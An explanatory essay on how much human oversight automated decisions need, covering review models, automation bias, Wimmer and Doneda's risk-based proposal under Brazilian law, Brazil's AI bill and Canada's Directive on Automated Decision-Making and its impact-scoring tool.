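# How much human oversight an automated decision needs: scaling it by risk, transparency and effect on fundamental rights

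## What human oversight is and how its intensity can vary

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person monitors a decision-making system and its outputs and has the power to intervene. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a human makes while relying heavily on software's output. Welfare agencies, banks, employers and police forces make many such decisions, and laws and internal rules often require human oversight of them. The amount of oversight required varies a good deal from place to place.

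*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that oversight must be deliberate. An organisation must assign people to the role, train them and give them a place in its structure. Under this definition, an employee who happens to see the system's output now and then is not overseeing it.

### One benefit decision, handled in four ways

Suppose a woman receives housing benefit. Software at the agency compares the income she declared with her tax records and scores her claim for likelihood of fraud. Her score is high, and under the agency's rules a high score is grounds for stopping payment.

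In one version of the story, an official opens her file with the score on the screen, and the payments continue until the official decides. That official is "in the loop", which means no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it.

In another version, the system issues the stop notices itself. An official watches them on a dashboard and can cancel any notice before it takes effect, but if the official does nothing, the payments stop. This is a human on the loop. Some texts call the same arrangement "over the loop", but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses that phrase only for people who set a system's objectives and review its aggregate performance.

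The agency could also stop the payments first and open the file only if the woman objects. This review on request depends on her knowing that she can object and managing to do so.

An automated system can also operate with no human review, leaving the human "out of the loop". Michigan's unemployment agency came close to this with a system called MiDAS. According to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), MiDAS flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not check, charged them with fraud, and, if they did not reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. It wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Some lost their homes, and about 3,000 joined a class action that settled for $20 million.

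A later audit found that 93 percent of the system's fraud findings were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44 percent where a human reviewer took part. Human review seems to have helped, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap may not be due to the reviewers alone. An error rate of 44 percent is still far too high for accusations of fraud.

### Four things that "more oversight" can mean

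The intensity of human oversight depends on what share of cases a person sees, whether they see them before or after the decision takes effect, how closely they check, and what power they have to change the result. An agency can strengthen oversight in one of these ways while weakening it in another, sometimes without noticing.

When review hours are fixed, officials who review a larger share of decisions must review each one in less depth. In an invented example, an agency makes 1,000 stop decisions a day, 100 of them wrong, and has five officials who each have seven hours for review. If they review every case, each case gets about two minutes. If they review a random 100, each case gets about twenty. The detection rate (s) is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects, and the wrongful change rate (f) is the share of right outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes. In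 this example, s is 10 percent with two minutes per case and 60 percent with twenty, and f is 1 percent either way.

Reviewing every case then corrects 10 errors a day and creates 9 new ones, for a net reduction of one. The random sample, a tenth of the cases, contains about 10 errors, of which the officials correct 6 while creating about 1, for a net reduction of about five. Different rates could reverse this result. If a two-minute look caught half the errors, full review would remove far more errors than sampling. We therefore learn very little from the share of cases reviewed until we know other quantities, such as how many errors the officials correct and create.

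How long a proper check takes depends on what the reviewer has to decide. For example, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives this example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

A reviewer who acts before the decision takes effect can prevent the harm, but usually has limited time. A later review can take as long as it needs, but by then the woman in the example may have missed her rent. The EDPS warns that reviewers often look at sampled decisions only after the agency has carried them out, and that people outside the sample may never learn that something went wrong. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

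Reviewers can lack authority in practice even when they have it formally. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the formal power to override the algorithm, meaning they could change its output or refuse to follow it. But the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to use that power, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

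Oversight also varies in whether the overseer can change only individual results or the system itself. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) contrasts a court's reversal of a biased official's decision, which does little for anyone else, with an order to improve an algorithm, which affects every case the algorithm handles. An auditor who reads fifty files a year and can have the software rewritten may therefore change more outcomes than a caseworker who reads thousands but can only correct decisions one at a time.

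### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think that arranging the four versions of the benefit decision on a single scale, with "in the loop" at the top, hides a difference in the human's causal role. In their terms, involvement is constitutive if the process needs the person's contribution, such as an approval, to produce a decision. It is corrective if the process runs to its end by default but the person can stop it or change what it produces. An influential older scale of automation places an example of each side by side, "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time", as if the second were just a little more automated.

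A simple test of the official's role is what happens when they are off sick. Files pile up if the official must approve each decision before it takes effect, but stop notices go out as usual if the official's role is only to halt the system when needed.

Corrective involvement can happen at different times. It is synchronous if the person can intervene before the individual decision takes effect, even if that means holding the day's notices for an evening check. It is asynchronous if the person reviews past operation and adjusts how the system will behave in future. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, classes the periodic reviews it examined as asynchronous. Involvement is anticipatory if the person sets limits on what the system may do before it runs. Review on request doesn't fit neatly into these categories because it happens after the decision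 has taken effect, like asynchronous review, but aims to reverse one claimant's result rather than change how the system behaves in future.

The distinction explains how someone can be in the loop without providing oversight. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the process and intervene in it in order to reduce its risks substantially. Requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee any of this. An official who has to approve four hundred stop notices a day may click "approve" on all of them without examining any.

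One cause of such clicking is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An official shows this bias if he stops a claimant's benefit because her score is high, even though he has her correct payslip on his desk. Experiments can test how strong the tendency is and what weakens it. The EDPS concludes that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signed it. Organisations can still benefit from having that signature. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises developers for offering a human in the loop as reassurance with too little examination of what the human's oversight amounts to, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there mainly to show that somebody has done something.

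Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for the corrective role, so a gatekeeper doesn't count partly by definition. But they allow that one person can hold both roles, since the official who must sign can also stand back from the score and question it. They worry about whether that official keeps enough distance to do this well. Someone who has worked with a system for years may have learned to see risk the way the system represents it, and then part of the judgement that ought to check the system comes from the system itself. They suggest having a separate person review patterns across many cases, or building software that shows where the official's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. They concede that neither remedy removes the tension.

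### Catching errors and making decisions legitimate

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons policymakers might have for putting a human in the loop, including slowing a system down and protecting jobs, and observe that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind. Most of the disagreement about how much oversight a decision needs concerns two of these reasons: a person may catch errors, and a person may make a decision legitimate even when it contains no error.

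"Error" here covers several kinds of problem. The tax record might belong to another woman with the same name. The record could also be right but the conclusion wrong, because she has already reported the extra income and repaid the money. Or the scores might run high for everyone in her neighbourhood because of how the agency investigated fraud in the past. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, finds similar worries behind oversight rules, namely that algorithms are less accurate and less fair than their promoters hope, and that fixed rules cannot respond to an individual's circumstances.

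Now suppose that the score was right and she did hide income. She may still want to know why the payments stopped and who decided it, and to have somebody hear her side. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as the widespread belief, among people subject to some power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. He argues that accuracy alone does not produce this belief, because people see even a correct decision as arbitrary if it comes without reasons they can follow. Others argue from dignity. In the strong form of the argument that Crootof and colleagues describe, a machine's decision on a serious matter treats a person as an object, and only a human decision-maker can avoid that. In the weaker form, the human matters for what they do, such as considering the particular case or letting the person contest the result.

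Improving the software affects these reasons differently. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) explain why in the case of job applicants in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* If applicants value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, its value should rise with the number of wrongful rejections, but if they value the standing and respect it expresses, it can keep its value however accurate the system becomes.

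The same reasoning applies to the amount of oversight. Someone who cares only about errors should send reviewers where the system is weak, withdraw them as it improves, and remove them altogether where they introduce more errors than they correct. Someone who cares about legitimacy has no such reason to withdraw reviewers, and may want an oversight floor, a minimum of human involvement that no other safeguard can reduce. In the example with invented numbers, the sampling agency made fewer errors but left 900 people a day without human review.

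Legitimacy does not always require more human involvement, however. Abiri would accept decisions made without a person if the system's principles were published, people received short letters giving reasons when the consequences were serious, and those who contested the result got a credible second look. Review on request might provide most of that but do little about errors, because the people who complain may not be the people the system wronged. An essay in the magazine Psyche describes a hypothetical case in which mostly wealthy parents appeal against low grades that their children deserved. If flawed human reviewers give way, more grades are wrong than before. Under the strong dignity argument, by contrast, a person must be involved in every serious decision, even if that person never finds a mistake.

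In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider social effects, and concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision-maker. He would usually prefer a court-enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision. But he holds that machines should not make decisions that involve morally charged judgements. He also argues that the real dispute is about when humans take part, since they are involved in any machine decision at some stage. His argument weighs against requiring the same human involvement in every decision, but much less against requiring more for some decisions than for others.

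### Rights, explainability and auditability

One scholarly proposal uses four parameters to set how much human oversight an automated decision needs. Much of the wider discussion focuses on how the decision affects people's rights and how open the system is to inspection.

Fundamental rights are rights that constitutions and human rights treaties protect, such as liberty, privacy, equality and a fair procedure. The Michigan case involved the right to a fair procedure. When the State of Michigan (2022) announced the settlement, it described a lawsuit over the seizure of paychecks and tax refunds "without due process".

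Explainability is how far someone can state the reasons for a particular output in terms a person can follow. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because her debts were too high for her income. Auditability is how far an outsider can test a system and reconstruct its past decisions from records. An inspector might rerun last year's benefit claims, for instance, and see which data produced each score. Michigan fell short on auditability too. Carr writes that when claimants challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for them.

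A system can be easy to explain but hard to audit, or the reverse. A short points formula is easy to explain, but if the agency keeps no records, nobody can establish later what it did to a given claimant. A large neural network may be impossible to explain simply, yet it can still be tested thoroughly if the agency keeps full logs and lets outsiders run cases through it. Explanations mostly help the claimant and the official on her case, while audits help someone looking for a pattern across thousands of cases. The EDPS is wary of concluding that a system which explains itself well needs less human checking, because a coherent explanation can also make a wrong output more convincing to the person who is supposed to catch it.

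## A proposal to vary human intervention by four parameters

Brazil's data protection law lets people ask for a review of automated decisions about them, but it doesn't say that a human must carry out the review or how serious a decision must be before the right applies. In *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, Wimmer and Doneda (2021) respond to this kind of vagueness by asking which decisions need a human, and suggest that the answer can be a matter of degree. Miriam Wimmer was a director of Brazil's data protection authority, and Danilo Doneda had coordinated the drafting of the bill behind the law.

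### Review "by a natural person"

Article 20 of the law, which dates from August 2018, covers decisions that affect a person's interests and that an organisation makes solely by automated processing of their personal data. It expressly includes decisions that define someone's credit or consumer profile. On request, the organisation must give clear information about its criteria and procedures, as far as trade secrets allow.

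The original article provided for review "by a natural person", the legal term for a human being rather than a company. Later in 2018, a provisional measure, a presidential decree that Congress must confirm, deleted those words. Congress restored human review in a new paragraph when it turned the measure into an ordinary law, but the president vetoed that paragraph.

The president's stated reason was that human review of every automated decision would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable. He also expected it to interfere with credit-risk analysis, which would hurt the supply and pricing of consumer credit and in turn affect inflation and monetary policy.

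This reasoning treats human review as all or nothing, which seems to misrepresent the paragraph he vetoed. That paragraph told the data protection authority to consider an organisation's nature and size, or the volume of its processing, when regulating human review, so the authority could probably have eased the burden on start-ups. Wimmer and Doneda object instead that these criteria were all about the business and had little to do with protecting the individual. A wrongly refused mortgage does the applicant the same harm whether the lender is small or large.

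The veto left Brazilian lawyers arguing over whether one program may review another program's decision. It's also unclear which "interests" count. Read literally, the article might entitle someone to a review of the decision to show them a particular advert.

### Technical failures and failures of delegation

Wimmer and Doneda start from what can go wrong to work out when a decision needs a human. Some failures are technical, such as poor data, faulty programming or a system finding a pattern that wasn't there. In October 2020 the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle announced that cameras with automatic ball tracking would film its matches for fans at home, but the cameras kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball. More serious cases arise when a system learns from historical records and reproduces the discrimination in them.

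Better data and testing can reduce technical failures. Some scholars whom Wimmer and Doneda cite, including Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman, expect algorithms to make fewer errors than people, partly because algorithms can avoid human cognitive biases. If all failures were technical, the case for human intervention would weaken as systems improved.

But there can also be a failure of delegation, where people hand a machine a judgement it shouldn't make. Wimmer and Doneda mean decisions that depend on perceptions or values that machines cannot, in principle, know, such as compassion, and decisions where right and wrong are subjective. One of their examples is a self-driving car that is about to crash and cannot spare all three people involved (its passenger, a child and an elderly person). Research across many countries found that the answer people accept varies a good deal with culture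 and religion, so an engineer has no neutral answer to program.

Autonomous weapons are another example. Even if such a weapon performed as well as the law of war requires, there would still be a question about whether a human may be so far removed from choosing the target. They think similar questions could arise over prison sentences, hospital beds and, sometimes, the moderation of social networks.

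The idea of a failure of delegation contains two claims, that machines make such judgements badly and that they shouldn't make them even if they do it well. The first claim depends on the technology, and some of the article's illustrations, such as chatbots that give absurd answers and translations that make no sense, are much less typical of AI now than they were in 2021. The second claim is about legitimacy and doesn't depend on error rates, so only it could justify a lasting requirement for a human. Wimmer and Doneda seem to recognise this. They treat whether machines really think as a secondary question, like whether submarines can swim, because the systems already make choices that deeply affect people's lives.

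### What raises the need for a human

Wimmer and Doneda propose that an organisation consider a decision's consequences and its nature. The consequences, for groups as well as individuals, include present and future effects on fundamental rights, the risk of discrimination, and whether anyone can undo the result. The decision's nature increases the need for a human when right and wrong are subjective, or when the decision depends on values that are inaccessible to a machine.

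Irreversibility differs from the other parameters because it affects when a human should intervene as well as whether one is needed. A right to review does little for someone who has already suffered permanent harm, although an explanation might still help them claim compensation. A human would therefore have to act before such a decision takes effect, and in some cases throughout the life of the system, from research to maintenance. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which the proposal cites, calls for a human to make the final decision where effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, and in decisions about life and death.

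They suggest that organisations could make these judgements through impact assessments, with independent experts for the harder ethical questions. But they add that an assessment can reveal risks that human review would not fix. If an agency collects far more personal data than it needs, for instance, careful review by an official at the end of the process doesn't solve the problem.

Human intervention in an automated system can be weaker or stronger, which the proposal illustrates with three aircraft. In the first, a person enters only the origin and destination, and the aircraft does everything else. The second also flies itself, but a pilot supervises the whole journey. In the third, the automatic system handles only take-off and landing, and the pilot does the rest.

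The example measures how much work people have delegated but not how well they check it, since a supervising pilot may be half asleep. Wimmer and Doneda discuss this problem under the heading of human capacity. A reviewer may be unable to find an error because the system is opaque, or may face too many decisions to assess them one by one. Many people also believe that machines are more accurate than humans, so a reviewer who departs from the output has to justify doing so, sometimes to a standard that nobody could meet. This last obstacle differs slightly from automation bias, because the reviewer may be sure that the machine is wrong and still decide that disagreeing isn't worth the trouble.

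They also point out that human involvement can become outdated. An operator who activates an autonomous weapon assumes certain things about who is in the area. The longer the weapon waits before it attacks, the less likely those assumptions are to hold, particularly in a crowded place.

### What can lower it

On the other side, Wimmer and Doneda list features that can partly make up for what they call a "deficit of humanity" and so justify milder forms of intervention. Their summary gives four: transparency together with auditability, explainability, a low potential impact on fundamental rights, and the user's participation in configuring and using the system. They don't claim the list is complete. They accept milder intervention only if the resulting decisions are still legitimate, trustworthy, fair and open to human understanding in their main elements.

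The detailed discussion treats transparency and explainability as one parameter and barely covers auditability separately. This parameter ranges from deterministic algorithms, whose results people can always predict and understand, to "strong black boxes", where nobody can establish how the system reached its output, which information was decisive, or even how the variables rank in importance. For systems in between, explanation techniques can help people compare a decision with plausible alternatives and challenge it.

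The proposal includes a risk matrix for impact on rights. Where the potential impact is lower, more generic forms of human intervention may be enough, and good transparency may even remove the need for direct intervention. As the impact rises, more specific forms may become necessary, until an organisation would do better not to automate the decision.

The remaining parameter is how much control the affected person has over the system. If she can switch off a criterion or change its weight, this can affect whether, when and how she may demand human intervention. If she has enough control, they suggest, the decision might no longer count as solely automated.

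They therefore conclude that human review is not necessary in every case. They see it as one way to make decisions legitimate, trustworthy, fair and understandable, which is what matters ethically.

### Trade-off or floor?

Wimmer and Doneda don't say how to combine the parameters. One natural way is to put them all into one total, so that high transparency can offset a high impact. Another is to let impact set a minimum level of oversight, however transparent the system is.

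The article gives some support to both readings. Its general statement that milder intervention is acceptable if other mechanisms ensure good decisions makes no exception for serious ones, which favours the trade-off. But its discussion of the risk matrix allows transparency to replace direct intervention only for decisions with a lower potential impact, which looks more like a minimum level of direct intervention for serious decisions.

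Suppose a city ends a family's housing benefit once the household's income has been above a published limit for three months in a row. Software applies the rule, and anyone can check the result by hand. The letter to the family states the limit, the months and the amounts. One family goes over the limit because a grandmother has moved in so they can nurse her, and her pension now counts as household income, even though nearly all of it is spent on her medicines.

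Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city scores the impact of ending the benefit at 8 out of 10 and gives the rule 6 points for transparency. The family has no control over the settings, so it earns no points for that. The trade-off reading subtracts 6 from 8 and gets 2, which the city might treat as low enough for review on request. Under the floor reading, the city might say that any impact of 7 or more requires an official to look at the case before payments stop. The 6 points could then save the official some time, but they couldn't remove the official. (Canada's federal directive also ties human involvement to an impact score, which comes from a questionnaire.)

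If an opaque model with only 1 point for transparency had ended the benefit instead, the subtraction would leave 7, and on either reading the city would probably want an official to decide. A film recommendation would need little human intervention on either reading. So the choice between them matters mainly for decisions that are both easy to explain and serious for the person affected, as many decisions under welfare rules are.

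Among other things, the official checks for technical failures, such as a pension entered twice. The letter also gives the family a chance to spot such an error, but they have to read it, understand it and object before the rent is due. If they lose their home first, the review comes too late, and Wimmer and Doneda's point about irreversible effects applies. The city could reduce this problem without adding an official by continuing to pay until the family has had time to object. That would lower the impact of the decision, so it should count on both readings.

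Transparency helps much less with a failure of delegation. If a letter clearly explains that a sick woman's pension counts against the family that nurses her, the family knows what to argue against. But explaining how the rule works doesn't settle whether it should apply to them.

One could reply that people, not the machine, made the value judgement here when they wrote the rule, and that publishing the rule lets voters hold them responsible.

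This reply has some force for a published income limit, but the people who wrote the rule were thinking of a typical household and may never have considered one like this. If a model learned its criteria from past cases, perhaps nobody has judged even the typical household, and an explanation only describes what the model does. Transparency therefore seems able to help with a failure of delegation only where a person made the value judgement and the explanation traces the decision back to that judgement. Even this may not be enough for autonomous weapons, because the worry there is how far the human is from the particular killing.

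Involving an official doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. If the law requires officials to apply the income limit, one who reads about the grandmother and sympathises may still stop the payments. A useful minimum requirement would have to require an official's involvement and specify the official's power to make exceptions. The city could also send only unusual households to an official, much as German tax law takes some returns out of automatic processing.

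On balance, the floor reading fits the article better. Early on, Wimmer and Doneda say that involving a human in a decision can be an ethical component in itself, but in their conclusion they treat human review as an instrument. These statements are hard to reconcile if enough transparency can always replace the human, but they are consistent if some decisions require a human and others don't. The weakness of this reading is that Wimmer and Doneda never say where the floor should be, and an agency that wanted fewer reviewers could easily set it so that only decisions with a very high impact require a human.

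### The burden on the user

User control is the one mitigating feature that might address a failure of delegation directly, because it brings a person's own values into the decision. Wimmer and Doneda's example is a recommendation system with filters that users set. If a user sets how much violence she wants in her film suggestions, the system doesn't have to infer that subjective preference. Online platforms offer several such settings. But user control works only where the values at stake are the user's to choose, so the family in the example cannot set its own income limit, and a borrower cannot make the bank ignore her debts.

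Wimmer and Doneda also concede an objection from a 2020 article on recommender systems by Milano, Taddeo and Floridi. User-centred design can encourage transparency, but it makes the user wholly responsible for protecting rights and for making the application useful. A user who never opens the settings page gets only the protection the defaults provide, and the company can point out that she was free to change them.

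Wimmer and Doneda accept this point and extend it. They add that rights to review and explanation can also put a heavy burden on the individual, and may help too late when someone has already lost their liberty or been physically harmed. They quote the legal scholars Edwards and Veale, who warn that rights which are too hard to use create an illusion of progress. Wimmer and Doneda therefore want the debate to include wider governance and supervision of automated decisions, adapted to the circumstances and to the risks for the people affected.

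This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the proposal. If individuals can't be expected to protect themselves, user control should justify only a small reduction in human oversight, and perhaps none where the stakes are high. The same applies to review on request, which is what the family was left with under the trade-off reading. "Governance" is also too vague a term unless someone specifies who supervises whom, and with what powers.

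### Brazil's AI bill

A bill before Brazil's Congress, PL 2338/2023, would tie legal duties to risk more directly than Article 20 does. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. According to Brasil de Fato (2024), the bill sorts AI systems into risk levels based on their impact on human life and fundamental rights, and sets different rules for each level. This approach is close to Wimmer and Doneda's risk matrix.

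For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the bill also requires an algorithmic impact assessment before the system reaches the market and updates throughout its life, as quoted in a presentation on the website of the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house. Bravo (2026) studied the rules in Section III of the bill on contesting automated decisions and putting a human in the loop.

How much oversight a system gets under such a scheme depends heavily on who classifies it. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a civil society coalition, argues that the preliminary risk assessment in Article 12 should be compulsory. This seems right, since a developer who skips the assessment may never learn that the stricter duties apply. Exceptions are also in dispute. In slides for the Câmara dos Deputados, an expert singles out a paragraph of Article 8 on the absence of human oversight and proposes that each sector's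 regulator decide the matter.

The bill is not yet law. The Senate sent it to the lower house in March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. In June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, ruled out an early vote because the rapporteur was still writing his report and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. By July Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. By October 37 other proposals were attached to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

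In late November the bill was still stalled. Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blames a group of deputies aligned with the large technology platforms. He says the platforms' strategy is to delay the vote as long as possible and then leave matters such as risk classification to later regulation. If that happened, Brazil could end up with a law that bases duties on risk without saying how to classify it.

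A separate bill on the rights of AI consumers may restore some of what the veto removed. The bill includes a right to human review of automated decisions, and a congressional committee approved it in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

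## Canada's directive: a questionnaire score decides when a human must decide

In 2019, Canada's federal government adopted a method for classifying its own departments' AI systems by risk, while Brazil's Congress is still debating how to classify such systems. A department fills in a questionnaire about its system, and the resulting score determines, among other things, whether a human must make the final decision.

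The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is the committee of ministers that sets management rules for the federal public service, so the directive is binding internal policy rather than an act of Parliament.

### Which decisions the directive covers

The directive applies to administrative decisions, meaning decisions that officials make under legal powers and that affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a permit and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system can fall under the directive even if an officer makes the final decision. It's enough that the system gives the officer a score, a summary or a recommendation.

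The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which is excluded by its own statute. It also doesn't cover national security systems, although the government encourages departments to comply as far as they can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department significantly modifies them.

The directive also excludes systems that only apply a clear legal rule. The guide's example is a system that limits a program to people aged 18 or over because the regulations require it. If a federal department ran the housing benefit from the earlier example, its income limit might well qualify for this exemption. The rule's transparency would then be enough to exempt the decision, and nobody would have to score the impact of stopping the payments, however serious it was for the family.

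### What rises with the impact level

The directive has four impact levels, from Level I (little to no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). Under the April 2023 text, a system at Level I or II may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, humans must intervene at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision.

In the upper tier, a person therefore sees every case before the decision takes effect and has the power to decide it. But the 2023 wording doesn't specify how closely the person must examine each case, so in Baum and Laux's terms it guarantees a gate but not oversight.

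Other duties rise with the level as well. The table compares the two ends of the scale in the 2023 text.

| Requirement | Level I | Level IV |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | None required | Set intervention points and a human final decision |
| Peer review | None | At least two experts, or publication of the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice, plus published documentation on the system |
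| Explanation | A general one for common results | An individual one with any refusal |
| Staff training | None | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | Treasury Board |

The requirements don't all begin at the same level. For example, peer review begins at Level II, while compulsory training courses and approval by the department's most senior official begin at Level III.

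The government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, the main aims were more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The government's 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept two tiers of human involvement but described them more fully. In the lower tier, the system could still decide alone, but humans would take part in quality assurance and could override its decisions. In the upper tier, humans would have to review the system's outputs for "accuracy and appropriateness" and make the final decision.

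This wording would bring the directive closer to requiring real oversight. The draft also required departments to record complaints and human overrides, and to use them to find and correct problems. If officers kept overriding a system for the same reason, the records would give the department grounds to change the system. For Level I, the lowest level, which had almost no duties, the draft added a public notice, basic training and approval by an assistant deputy minister.

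### How the answers become a level

According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (page dated May 2026), human involvement still increases with the level. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (what the department is doing to manage the risks), worth up to 77.

The calculation is short. Call the total of the risk points R and the total of the mitigation points M. Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so:

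- if M is below 61.6, the current score is R;
- if M is 61.6 or more, the current score is 0.85 × R.

The tool then expresses the current score as a percentage of 169. Level I runs from 0 to 25 percent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75 and Level IV from 76 to 100.

Suppose a department is planning software to decide applications for a disability grant, and its questionnaire answers add up to 92 risk points. This is 54 percent of 169, so the project is at Level III and a human must make the final decision on each application. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, its risk score falls by 15 percent to 78.2 points, or 46 percent. This puts the project at Level II, where the 2023 rule lets the software decide alone. With 61 mitigation points, the department would get no deduction, and a human would still have to make the final decisions.

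The 62 points may reflect useful safeguards. The mitigation questions include data quality, privacy, audit trails, reasons that the system produces for its decisions, and ways for people to challenge the result. An audit trail can help someone discover an error afterwards, but it doesn't ensure that a person reviews the file before the grant is refused. A department can also get the deduction without consulting anyone, because consultations are worth 10 of the 77 points and full marks for everything else would give it 67.

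The deduction removes the need for a human decision for projects with raw scores from roughly 86 to 100, about a third of the Level III band. It can't move a project down by more than one level, so a Level IV project that drops to Level III still needs a human to decide.

The deduction is also all or nothing. A department's first 61 mitigation points don't change its level, and neither do any points above 62. As far as the score goes, a department with 40 points has little to gain from adding one more safeguard, while one with 60 has a strong reason to look for two more points. It may choose safeguards more for how easily it can add them than for how much they protect applicants.

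### Can safeguards lower the level?

According to the tool's page, mitigation measures should reduce risks, but implementing them "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". The grant example appears to contradict this.

The statement is consistent with the arithmetic because it is about the measures that the directive prescribes once a project has its level. A Level III project must have peer review, for example, and completing the review doesn't turn it into a Level II project. The 62 mitigation points in the example came from answers to the questionnaire, which were counted before the project had a level.

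However, the page adds that a new assessment with updated information can change the level, and departments are expected to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. Suppose the grant project has 55 mitigation points at the first assessment, which puts it at Level III. While building the system, the department improves its audit trail and its process for challenging decisions. By the second assessment it has 62 points, so the project is at Level II and the human decision-maker is optional. The directive may have required some of those improvements anyway. Implementing a measure can therefore lower the level, but only through the next questionnaire.

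The Canadian method in effect lets other safeguards replace a human decision, though only within a limited range of scores. Better data and records may justify this if the official is there only to catch errors, but not if the official is there to make the decision legitimate.

### What the points measure

The risk points come from six areas.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
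| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The questionnaire covers explainability in its algorithm area, along with topics such as whether the algorithm keeps learning in use and how it uses protected characteristics. That area accounts for 15 of the 169 points, or about 9 percent, and explainability accounts for only some of those 15. A department that replaced a simple points formula with a model nobody could interpret would raise its score only slightly.

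Such a change could still matter near a boundary between levels. A project with 80 points from the other areas and none for the algorithm scores 47 percent, which is Level II. With the maximum 15 algorithm points, it scores 56 percent, which is Level III. But good marks for mitigation would then deduct 14.25 points, almost as many as the algorithm added, and return the project to Level II.

The low weight for explainability may be reasonable, as the housing benefit example suggests. It is harder to defend giving data slightly more points than impact. The data questions cover matters close to the individual, such as personal information and bias, but they also cover the security classification of the information. A leak of classified material is a serious risk, but it isn't obvious why that risk should help decide whether a human considers someone's grant application.

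A more basic problem is that the tool adds the areas together. Impact covers rights, health, economic interests, how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed. A project with every available point for impact and for the type of decision, and none in the other four areas, would score 60 points, or 36 percent, and be at Level II. To reach Level III, it would need about 26 more points from those four areas, which include its data and algorithm. No real project would have this profile, but the calculation shows that even the most serious possible effect on people cannot by itself require a human decision.

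The score assigns the level, and irreversibility is one of many sources of points. Yet the directive's 2023 text describes Level IV decisions as ones that often lead to irreversible and perpetual effects. Under the floor reading of Wimmer and Doneda's proposal, a severe enough impact would require a human regardless of the other answers. The Canadian tool could have such a floor if certain answers, such as that nobody can undo the decision, automatically placed a project at Level III or above.

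### Unknown answers, self-scoring and a sharp line

Departments often can't answer every question, particularly at the start of a project. The tool's page tells them to "select the lowest score option" when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about, but incautious for risk questions. For example, a department that doesn't know whether its system will harm people with disabilities is supposed to choose the answer that adds the fewest risk points.

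The second assessment, before launch, should correct some of this. But by then the department may have designed its process and staffing around a Level II system. Adding officials to decide every case would be expensive, and the people completing the questionnaire would know it. Giving unknown risks the highest score would avoid this problem and give departments a reason to find the answers early, but some harmless projects would start with heavier duties than they need.

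The department that wants the system also answers the questions about it, and the official responsible runs the program that will use it. As a check on this, the department must publish the final results and may have to produce evidence on request, and the Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance. Peer review is another check, and the 2024 draft would have had experts review the assessment as well as the system. But Level I projects need no peer review, so a department that scores its project too low may avoid the experts who could have pointed out the mistake.

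Departments that answer honestly can also get the score wrong. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments often ran the early assessments, and that assessments improve when legal and subject specialists take part. A software engineer who understands the model may know little about how losing a work permit affects a family.

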